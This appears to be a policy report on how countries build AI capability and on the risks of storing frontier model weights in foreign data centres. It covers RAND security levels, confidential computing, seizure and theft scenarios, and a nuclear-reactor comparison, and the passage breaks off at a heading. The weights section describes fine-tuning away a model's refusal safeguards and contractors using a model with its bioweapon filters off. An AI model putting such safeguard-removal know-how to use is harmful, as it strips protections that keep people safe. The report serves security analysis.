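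### Kimi and DeepSeek

The strongest Chinese model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, gives it a score of 46 on version 5.0.1 of the index, while the American leader scores 65. More than a dozen cloud companies now offer Kimi, so Moonshot has apparently released the weights, which were still unavailable in October. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, ranks second among open-weight developers with a score of 33 for V4.1 Flash. That model is much cheaper to run because it uses 16 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 104 billion. Five of the six developers with the best open-weight models are Chinese.

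How far China trails depends on the task. International Business Times' *China Just Unveiled An AI Model That Rivals America's Best* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the previous Kimi model, K3, ranked ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at designing web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models. But in April, on Artificial Analysis's test of research-level physics, the three best open-weight models, all Chinese, scored between 4% and 12%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

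Of about 200 people who had signed DeepSeek's papers by early 2025, more than half had studied and worked only in China and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, according to Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, went from Tsinghua University in Beijing to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and did research at Google and Meta along the way.

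China did host one foreign institution that taught people a great deal, the research laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015, four researchers there published the residual network, whose central technique is used in nearly every large model today. Many of the laboratory's staff and interns later joined Chinese AI companies. They had learned by doing research with experienced colleagues, which did not require an American data centre nearby.

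Computing power was harder to get. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower connections to other chips, until the United States restricted that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days, and its engineers put much of their effort into reducing the data the chips had to exchange. Chinese developers have since relied on stockpiles, weaker Nvidia chips, Huawei's accelerators and, in some cases, machines rented in Southeast Asia.

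DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The embargo may well explain some of China's remaining gap with the United States. But China got closer to the frontier than any other country that has not reached it, while hosting essentially no foreign AI computing and while its own companies were renting computing abroad.

### South Korea's competition

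In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's best models. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) gives the fullest account.

| Date | What happened | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The ministry picked Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage from 15 consortia | 5 |
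| January 2026 | NC AI finished last, and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud | 3 |
| February 2026 | The start-up Motif Technologies won a supplementary contest | 4 |
| August 2026 | The ministry eliminated Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 | The ministry expects to choose the finalists | 2 |

For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on training data, much of it Korean books, news and television, and gave each team another $2 million to buy its own. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The chip grant had reached about 768 of Nvidia's newer B200s by the first half of 2026 and was due to rise to about 1,000 in the second half, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive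 next cut*. These figures seem to be per team, since Kan and colleagues say Motif alone had 768.

Koreans ran all of this computing. SK Telecom used its own cluster, Haein, and *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the company renting it out for the state project. The computing was also small in scale by the standards of a frontier data centre, with Motif's 768 chips drawing less than 2 megawatts.

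Naver lost its place because its entry used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to convert images and sound into a form the language model could process. The ministry allowed foreign designs but required teams to train every part from scratch. Naver said it had its own components and could swap them in at any time. It had some cause for complaint, because the ministry did not make the rule clear until the teams had submitted their models. Still, the rule is a sensible way to tell whether a country has built a model or adapted one.

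Motif's elimination was more surprising, because its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the index in August, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The UAE's K2 Horizon matched that score a few weeks later. Motif has fewer than 30 staff and had raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif 3 used about $15 million of computing, including failed experiments. The contest gave only 40 of its 100 points for benchmarks, with 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user tests, and Motif came last in both the reviews and the user tests. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert reviews and 5 in the user tests, so a large benchmark lead counted for less than a poor result in the user tests.

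*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry said it had weighed practical use as well as technology. This is a fair aim for a government that wants businesses to adopt the winning model. SK Telecom, for example, is preparing versions of its earlier model for the armed forces. But user testers knew which company had made each model, which may have helped the well-known companies.

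### How SK Telecom built A.X K2

SK Telecom's entry, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters and uses 33 billion for any one token. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company planned for about 70 days on 512 B200s. Pre-training, the main stage, covered 8.2 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 33 billion × 8.2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

or about two thirds of what the K2 Horizon flagship needed. The team had collected 16.2 trillion tokens and could afford to use only half of them. It scored each document for educational value and later for difficulty, then saved the hardest material for the end of training. More chips would have helped, but they would have had to be chips the team could control.

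The design of A.X K2 owes a lot to DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Models ordinarily compare each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. A.X K2 uses a DeepSeek method in which a small "indexer" scores the earlier tokens and the model compares each token with only the 2,048 that score highest, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token document. DeepSeek trained its indexer to imitate the full comparison before using it to select tokens. SK Telecom's engineers skipped that step and trained theirs on its own selections from the start, which took less computation and did not noticeably hurt quality. They showed absorptive capacity by understanding DeepSeek's paper well enough to improve on its method.

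American companies also helped from outside Korea. According to SK Telecom's model description page, *A.X K2*, the model's largest single source of English web text was a public dataset from Nvidia. English made up nearly 73% of the data in the first training stage and Korean about 15%. The team also used open-weight models to write some of its training data.

In SK Telecom's own tests, A.X K2 beat several strong Chinese models at competition mathematics and on some tests of Korean. It scored 41% on scientific programming, well behind Kimi K2.6's 53.5%. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* gives the model only 9 on the newest version of the index, compared with a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size.

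### Korea's second attempt

The 95% target now looks out of reach. Officials came to a similar view, telling reporters that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, had changed the scale of the competition. At the start of September, the leading model scored 66 on the index. Motif 3, with 47, had about 71% of that score and A.X K2 about 53%, assuming all three were scored on the same version of the index. On version 5.0.1, A.X K2 has only 14% of the leader's score. Because measured progress can change this much with the choice of tests, the target is a poor one to write into national policy.

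The government has therefore added a frontier project, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on data, and that companies would have to match the public investment. Work is due to start in March 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Some critics think the change came late. Lawmaker Han Dong-hoon, quoted in Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), pointed out that American and Chinese AI were already advancing when the contest began.

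Korea is also about to become a major host. In July 2026 it announced $919 billion of data-centre investment, with 8.4 gigawatts planned by 2029. Korean groups will build the data centres, but Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. If a Korean laboratory later comes close to the frontier, those tenants may get credit for it, but they should not be credited with the ability to train a large model, which SK Telecom, LG and Naver all had before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

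### Mistral and Meta's Paris laboratory

Three researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where both had done their doctoral research. In February 2023, they and 12 colleagues had published the paper on LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind's Paris office and had co-written the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Several other LLaMA researchers followed Lample and Lacroix to Mistral.

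Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, five months after it was founded. Two of its founders had just trained a similar model elsewhere, so they already had the judgement that a newcomer would have had to gain through expensive failed training runs. This is a clear case of capability transferring through talent and tacit knowledge.

Meta's sites in Ireland and France allow an unusually direct comparison. Meta built one of its large data centres in Ireland. In France it opened a research laboratory but no large data centre, and the laboratory's researchers trained LLaMA on machines elsewhere. France now has Mistral, while the best-known Irish language model is an adaptation of a later Llama. France also had other advantages, with about thirteen times Ireland's population and some of the world's best schools of mathematics. Those schools were part of the reason Meta chose Paris in 2015.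 Without the laboratory, Lample and his colleagues would probably still have been excellent researchers, but they might have gone to California to learn how to train large models, and stayed there.

Similarly, in Canada, two of Cohere's founders, Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, had worked at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Cohere as competing directly with the big American companies to sell models to businesses.

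Mistral began building models before it had a frontier data centre in France. For its first model, it thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. By late 2025 it was training Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips and had announced its own computing service, which was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris.

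Mistral raised money early, much of it from abroad. In June 2023, before it had released anything, it raised €105 million in a round led by the American investor Lightspeed. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips. Investors backed Mistral because of what its founders had learned at Meta and DeepMind, so that experience also helped to pay for its computing.

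In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. It scores 26 on the index, 8 points above the UAE's K2 Horizon and 20 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) breaks this score down into 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general knowledge, 19 for coding and 13 for science. France has reached the "build" level, but training at Meta's laboratory did not equip it to keep up with the leaders. Mistral's founders brought the methods of early 2023, and the company has since had to develop newer ones itself on a much smaller budget.

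### India, where both are happening

India is both inviting foreign data centres and funding its own models. In October 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and in December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure by 2029. Together, the two pledges are worth almost 30 times the budget of the state's IndiaAI Mission, which *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts at about $1.14 billion.

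The Mission subsidises about 38,000 chips, which Indian cloud companies run and rent out cheaply. It lent 4,096 H100s, which would draw roughly 7 megawatts, to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, for six months. Sarvam AI used them to build Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which it released in early 2026. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India.

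*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the 105B model scored 18 on the index, a clear improvement on the 8 scored by Sarvam's previous model, Sarvam M, which was adapted from Mistral Small. But OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size, scored 33 on the same version of the index. Sarvam 105B also solved 1.5% of a set of hard command-line programming tasks, compared with 20.5% for a Chinese model of similar size. An Indian company that wanted the best results in English would have done better to download a foreign model, though Sarvam built its models largely for Indian languages, which the index hardly tests.

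Sarvam could not have learned anything from Google's and Microsoft's new sites, because the pledges came only months before its models and most of the buildings did not yet exist. India's older foreign research laboratories are a better test. Microsoft has had one in Bengaluru since 2005, and Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, worked there and at IBM's Indian laboratory before helping to start AI4Bharat, a research group on Indian languages. Twenty years of hosting such laboratories gave India capable researchers but no company like Mistral. The most likely reason is that researchers learn from the work they do, and in 2022 the Paris teams were training large language models while the Bengaluru teams mostly were not.

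Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consultancy Accenture, offer a simple model of why machines alone may do little. They score a country's control over its AI models from 0 to 1:

control over models = effect of spending on models + θ × data × computing

Data and computing are also scores from 0 to 1, and θ sets how strongly they reinforce each other. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a country raises its computing score from 0.2 to 0.8. Control rises by 0.24 if its data score is 0.8, but by only 0.06 if its data score is 0.2. Singh and Sengupta assumed that the two scores should be multiplied and did not establish it from evidence. Korea's organisers seem to have shared the assumption, since they bought data and chips together. A foreign-run site would add even less in this model, because Singh and Sengupta define computing as infrastructure under the country's own control.

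### The four on one scale

Nobody publishes a full count of each country's AI chips by operator, so the foreign-run share can only be rough.

| Country | Model | Index, v5.0.1 | Known training computing | Foreign-run share of AI computing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2,048 H800s for DeepSeek-V3 | Close to none |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 3,000 H200s for Mistral Large 3 | Substantial in the cloud; Mistral is building its own |
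| South Korea | A.X K2 | 9 | 512 B200s | None for the contest; foreign tenants likely from the late 2020s |
| India | Sarvam 105B | No score | Up to 4,096 H100s | None for the Mission; large in planned sites |

South Korea's score of 9 understates its capability because its best model, Motif 3, has no score on the new index. K2 Horizon, which matched Motif 3 on the older index, scores 18 on the new one, so Motif 3 might score about the same. Edaily reported that Artificial Analysis called South Korea a clear third behind the United States and China, but that ranking used the older index, and Large 4 has probably put France ahead since.

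The table is only weak evidence that hosting does harm. The country with the least foreign-run computing has the best model, but only three of the countries have a score, and three countries will fall into any predicted order by chance one time in six. The countries were also chosen because they built something. A country that had no foreign data centres, tried to train a model and failed would be just as relevant, but much harder to find.

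Population alone doesn't explain the results, since China and India each have about 1.4 billion people and South Korea has about 52 million. Universities, and whether their graduates stay in the country, probably matter more. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That would tend to raise local capability in many countries at once, including those that host data centres.

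The four programmes are not independent of one another either. SK Telecom used DeepSeek's methods, Sarvam learned by working with Mistral's weights, and all four programmes could study what the others published. If China's developers stopped releasing their models, Korean and Indian models would probably improve more slowly, even if each country hosted the same data centres as before.

Even so, China, France and South Korea all built competitive models without first hosting foreign frontier data centres. It is unclear whether hosting would have helped any of them do so faster. South Korea may eventually provide evidence, because its developers' scores and chip counts are already on record, before the foreign tenants arrive.

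## Model weights held in another country

Access to model weights is the only channel that could give a host nation a finished capability all at once. Someone who copied a frontier model's weights could be using it within days, whereas developers in South Korea, France and China took years to learn how to train large models.

A developer can serve users abroad from data centres in its own country, without sending its weights overseas. But many ministries, hospitals and banks can't legally send their data abroad, and nearby machines respond faster. Running a model requires loading its weights into memory, so a data centre that answers requests locally normally holds a complete copy. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) inferred from where customers could use Anthropic's Claude models that the weights were in a large number of Amazon and Google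 data centres. The company that supplies the machines can ordinarily read anything in their memory, according to *Security Model*, a product guide from the Canadian developer Cohere.

### What the holder of a copy can do

The best-known study of the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It points out that someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while OpenAI had reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4.

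Running one copy of a frontier model takes little equipment. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic describes its model weights as "multi-terabyte". A 5-terabyte model, for example, would fit in the memory of 27 Nvidia Blackwell chips with 192 gigabytes each. Handling users' requests also takes memory, which would raise the total to about 40 chips. Data centres usually run 35,000 of these chips per 100 megawatts, so 40 would need about 115 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of a frontier data centre's power supply.

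The holder can also train the model further, for example for use in a new language or a new weapon. Further training can also undo the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights to make the model refuse certain requests. Other safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, are outside the model, so a stolen copy does not include them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and then redistribute the model widely.

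An incident at Anthropic shows how much control a developer would lose if its model weights were stolen. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. They had access for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, because the model was still on machines it controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off their copy.

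Finally, the holder can use the model's answers to train other models, as the UAE's K2 team did with Chinese and American open-weight models. Paying customers can do this too, but developers forbid it and look for signs of it. CSO Online's *Anthropic AI ultimatums and IP theft* (2026) mentions a campaign from China to extract Anthropic's technology. Someone with the weights could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, without the developer monitoring them.

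### What the weights leave out

The weights don't contain the know-how used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes this knowledge as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of it is brief enough to pass on in a conversation, which makes it harder to protect than weights. However, a thief can't get all of it by copying one file.

A thief who has only the weights is therefore stuck with one model while its developer builds the next. Serving the stolen model to a whole country also takes far more than 40 chips.

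There are two important exceptions. A site where a developer trains models may hold code and data as well as weights, so a theft there could reveal much more about how the models were trained. And a sufficiently capable model could help whoever steals it do AI research. Anthropic (2026) thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

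### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
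| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Encryption in use; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving users; eight independent layers of defence |

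The top level, SL5, assumes a formidable attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent attacker as 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

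One disputed measure was a limit on the rate of outgoing data. Copying a 5-terabyte model over a network takes about 11 hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes 15 months, by which time the model would be old, but the connection can still send thousands of words a second. Some experts considered this limit an excellent defence, while others thought it would be ineffective and would interfere with legitimate work. It offers less protection against someone who can enter the building.

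### Where the companies stood

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much further behind. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. The companies keep most of the details secret, so these are outsiders' judgements, but all three agree that no laboratory could reliably keep out a determined state.

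In February 2026, Anthropic said its protections were not meant to stop state attackers with novel methods, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. By October it had built prototype working environments with extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was starting to build its own. Google DeepMind's safety framework lists security levels SL2, SL3 and SL4 as targets but doesn't specify the measures needed to reach them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

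A developer also depends on the companies that run its machines. Habryka argued that weights are no more secure than the data centre that holds them, and that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft who wanted Claude's weights could probably have someone get them. Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that, within a year, one of the three would judge such an attempt on a competitor worth the risk. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied the same protections in its partners' clouds as elsewhere. But Anthropic said in another reply that the threat was out of scope, because it counted people with authorised access at its partners as insiders.

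These were American companies that were subject to American courts and had reputations to lose. A foreign government that controls the data centre has less to fear from American courts or damage to its reputation.

### Encryption in use

Companies routinely encrypt weights on disks and during transfer, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model, which is when they are most vulnerable. With confidential computing, the processor protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

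The developer keeps the decryption key and asks the remote machine for a signed description of its hardware and software, a process called attestation. The developer sends the key only if this check shows that the machine is genuine and nobody has tampered with it (Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*). The weights pass through the main processor on their way to the AI chip, so the processor, the chip and the link between them all need protection (Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025)).

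RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, though in 2024 they thought it was not ready for everyday use. It should stop a curious administrator, and it makes a hacker's job much harder. But in a foreign data centre, the host may have physical possession of the machine, and Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. They want tamper-resistant chips, but these features take years to develop.

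In principle, a machine could compute on weights or requests without decrypting them, but this is still far too slow. One such system produced about 0.2 tokens per second, according to *OpenPcc* (2026). At that speed, a 500-word answer would take nearly an hour.

### Seizure: the first day

Suppose a host government seizes a 100-megawatt site with 35,000 Blackwell chips. An American cloud company runs the site, and an American developer is using it to serve the 5-terabyte model described above, which is the best in the world that month.

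The host government's soldiers could occupy the data centre within an hour, and the government could legalise the seizure under its own law by decree. If the site were a data embassy, the seizure would break an international commitment, but that commitment wouldn't physically prevent it. The developer could claim compensation, but arbitration takes years and a tribunal can't retrieve a copy of the weights.

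On the first day, the important question is whether the government gets weights it can read. The developer would try to stop the model, delete its files and refuse any further requests for keys. If the developer acted in time, the government would have the chips and perhaps some encrypted files. If the soldiers cut off the site while the model was still running, the weights would be in the machines' memory, protected by hardware that was not designed for this situation. The government's specialists might extract the weights or lose them in the attempt.

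A political crisis would probably give the developer some warning, and deleting a model takes much less time than seizing a data centre. The chips are harder to disable remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch.

Most of the foreign engineers would stop work. Local technicians could keep the power and cooling running. If the country had its own cloud company, that company's engineers could start learning how the rest of the system worked.

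### Six months later

If the government did get the weights, its engineers would probably have the model running by now. At 40 chips per copy, the site could run 875 copies, each serving many users at once. The armed forces and intelligence services could use the model for anything, including work the developer would have refused to allow, and nobody abroad could see what they asked it.

A host government that seized the chips would suffer economically. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility in 2025 that a Gulf state might try this if AI became important enough, and noted that the United States could withdraw export licences if a host broke its side of a deal. After a seizure, the United States would almost certainly withdraw them, and might also freeze the host's American investments. Other foreign tenants would leave if they could.

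A shortage of spare parts would be a nuisance but manageable for the first six months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the training roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, about 8% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, the seized site would lose about 4% of its chips in six months, and engineers could use parts from broken machines to repair others.

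The model would become outdated faster than the chips. Its developer would probably have released at least one better model, and everyone except the host could buy access to it.

### Two years later

At the same failure rate, about 85% of the chips would still work. The model would probably be worse than several that anyone could download. By then the chips could be worth more than the weights, especially to a country with researchers who could use them.

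If a country like the UAE seized a model's weights, it would give up the steady supply of American chips it wants for many large sites in exchange for one model and one data centre. It can already use frontier models on Emirati soil as a customer, and it gets new ones as they come out. A seizure makes more sense for a government that expects to lose this access anyway, or one fighting a war in which six months of unrestricted use could be decisive. It would also make more sense if the model could do most of the work of building its successor, since the host might then keep up without the developer.

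### A free download in the same month

On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by 65 to 46. A government that seized Claude Fable's weights today would gain 19 points over the best model it could download for free.

That advantage might not last long. The previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1, was available by 1 September and scores 49 on nearly the same version of the index. As late as 27 October, the best downloadable model scored 32. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 at the start of September would have led users of downloadable models by at least 17 points. By early December, when Kimi's weights had apparently been released, the lead would have been about 3 points.

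This is only one case, and the gap closed quickly because of one unusually strong release. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, a stolen model would stay valuable for longer. The index measures general capability, so a stolen model could remain far ahead in a particular dangerous skill.

An attacker whose hacking model was even three months ahead of the defenders' could do serious harm before a free model caught up. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. But a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and schools is clearly better off downloading a free model.

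### A secret copy

A host that copied the weights without anyone noticing would avoid most of the drawbacks of a seizure. At first, the site would keep serving its customers, and the developer would have no reason to withhold keys, recall its staff or ask for sanctions.

The government would still have to defeat the encryption without disturbing machines that a foreign company was monitoring. It would probably need help from an insider. But it would have time, a legal right to inspect the building, and power over local staff and their families. RAND's estimates mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to reach a company from outside. RAND also warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

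After six months, the government could be running a stolen copy of the model on a few dozen chips elsewhere. A remote shut-off would disable only the official copies. Sanctions and the supply of spare parts would matter little as long as the theft stayed secret. To keep it secret, the government couldn't sell access or use the model too openly, because people might recognise the model's style and ask where it came from.

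If the host government secretly copied a model's weights, that first copy would be out of date after two years, as it would be after a seizure. But the developer would have kept sending new models to the site, so the government could have copied those too. This is the main reason to worry more about secret copying than about seizure, which can happen only once. If the developer found out, the host would face much the same sanctions as it would for seizing the data centre.

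### Theft by a third country

A third country, such as China, may also steal the weights by hacking the site or bribing someone who works there, possibly without the host's knowledge. The host's laws would favour the developer and its police might help, but the host could not enforce those laws against the other country.

A thief faces the same encryption as the host but has less control over the building. A thief with a strong AI industry could do more with the weights, though. Chinese developers have the expertise to analyse the model, compare it with their own and train new models on its answers. Some of its abilities might appear in Chinese models within six months. The stolen model would be obsolete in two years, but later Chinese models might still be better because of what their developers had learned from it. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that such a theft could wipe out years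 of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for a model that freely available ones nearly match in three months, but not for one that can do AI research.

Sanctions would be less effective against a country that stole the weights than against a host. The victim might not discover the theft for a long time, since according to RAND most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years. It would then have to prove who was responsible. Sanctions would also have less left to restrict in China's case, because China is already under American chip controls.

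### Does the location matter?

People who see storing model weights abroad as an acute risk emphasise that a host state has soldiers, courts and physical access to the machines, which their makers don't promise will withstand physical attack. Just Security adds that Washington has had less say over Gulf sites since July.

The opposing view is that weights are already vulnerable at home. A hacker can attack a server in Virginia from anywhere, and a laboratory at SL3 can't count on stopping a capable state. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked. Meta's first LLaMA leaked in 2023 through researchers the company had shared it with, and a Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access. CSIS's doubts about commercial security controls applied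 to American sites as well as Emirati ones.

A little arithmetic helps to separate the two views. Let H be the chance that someone steals a model at home in a given year, and F the chance that someone steals it from a foreign site. If the two are independent, the foreign site raises the total risk by

F × (1 − H)

Suppose F is 10%. If H is 50%, the foreign site adds 5 percentage points. If H is only 2%, it adds almost 10. These figures are invented, but they show that a foreign site matters more as security at home improves. Developers are trying to improve it, and the task force behind the SL5 standard wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If they succeed at home but keep serving the same models from ordinary data centres abroad, thieves will target the foreign sites instead.

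How much a foreign site adds to the risk of theft also depends on who the thief is. A Chinese hacking group already has many sites to choose from, so one more in the Gulf adds little risk unless its defences are weaker than the rest. The risk that the host itself seizes or secretly copies the weights comes almost entirely from keeping them there. That risk is probably small in any one year if the host depends on American chips, but it would rise in a war or if the host expected to lose its chip supply.

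Developers can limit the damage by choosing which models to send abroad. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are probably those that companies use only internally, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have tuned for dangerous skills. These have no customers in Abu Dhabi or Johor, so there is no commercial reason to put them there. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building. The decision is harder for the newest public model, because foreign customers want it as soon as it comes out.

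## Nuclear reactors supplied to other countries

Nuclear reactors are the best-studied case of a peaceful technology that could give its host a dangerous capability. Since the 1950s, a few countries have supplied reactors, fuel and training to dozens of others, which promised to use them peacefully. Enough countries have received this help for researchers to test statistically whether recipients became more likely to build bombs.

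A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to about 90% for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, but stays mixed with highly radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it. A country with a reactor but neither kind of plant can't make bomb material.

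### CIRUS and India's 1974 test

In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor, known as CIRUS. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first load of fuel, and the United States also supplied the reactor's heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and the material it produced only for peaceful purposes. The agreement did not provide for international inspections.

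CIRUS started up in 1960. Indian engineers ran it, and built a reprocessing plant nearby that used a chemical process the United States had published. A reactor like this makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. If CIRUS ran 70% of the time, it made about

40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.7 × 0.9 grams ≈ 9 kilograms a year

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries began to coordinate their export rules.

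CIRUS clearly raised India's capability, because it made the plutonium for its first bomb. Talent mattered too, and more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers had trained at American nuclear sites by 1974. India would probably still have built a bomb without Canada's help, but later. Its own large plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, did not start up until 1985, though India might have built it sooner without CIRUS.

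### Barakah

The UAE accepted much stricter terms in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, giving up both enrichment and reprocessing. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes this as the first agreement to meet what became known as the "gold standard".

That December, the UAE chose a South Korean group led by the power company KEPCO to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. The American agreement still mattered because the group's reactor design contained American technology. The UAE had hoped to start the first reactor in 2017 but only started it in 2020, partly because the operating staff needed more training. All four were in commercial operation by September 2024.

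Emirati engineers have increased local capability by learning to run a nuclear plant, but they have not learned to make its fuel. KEPCO did not need to teach them to design a reactor.

South Korea had once been a host itself. The American company Westinghouse supplied its first power reactor, which opened in 1978. In 1987 Korea signed a contract with another American company, Combustion Engineering, that included the transfer of reactor design technology. Korea paid separately for this transfer, as Taiwan did in its agreement with RCA, and Korean engineers used the technology to develop their own models. Korea went from buying a finished reactor to exporting one in about thirty years.

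### Civil agreements

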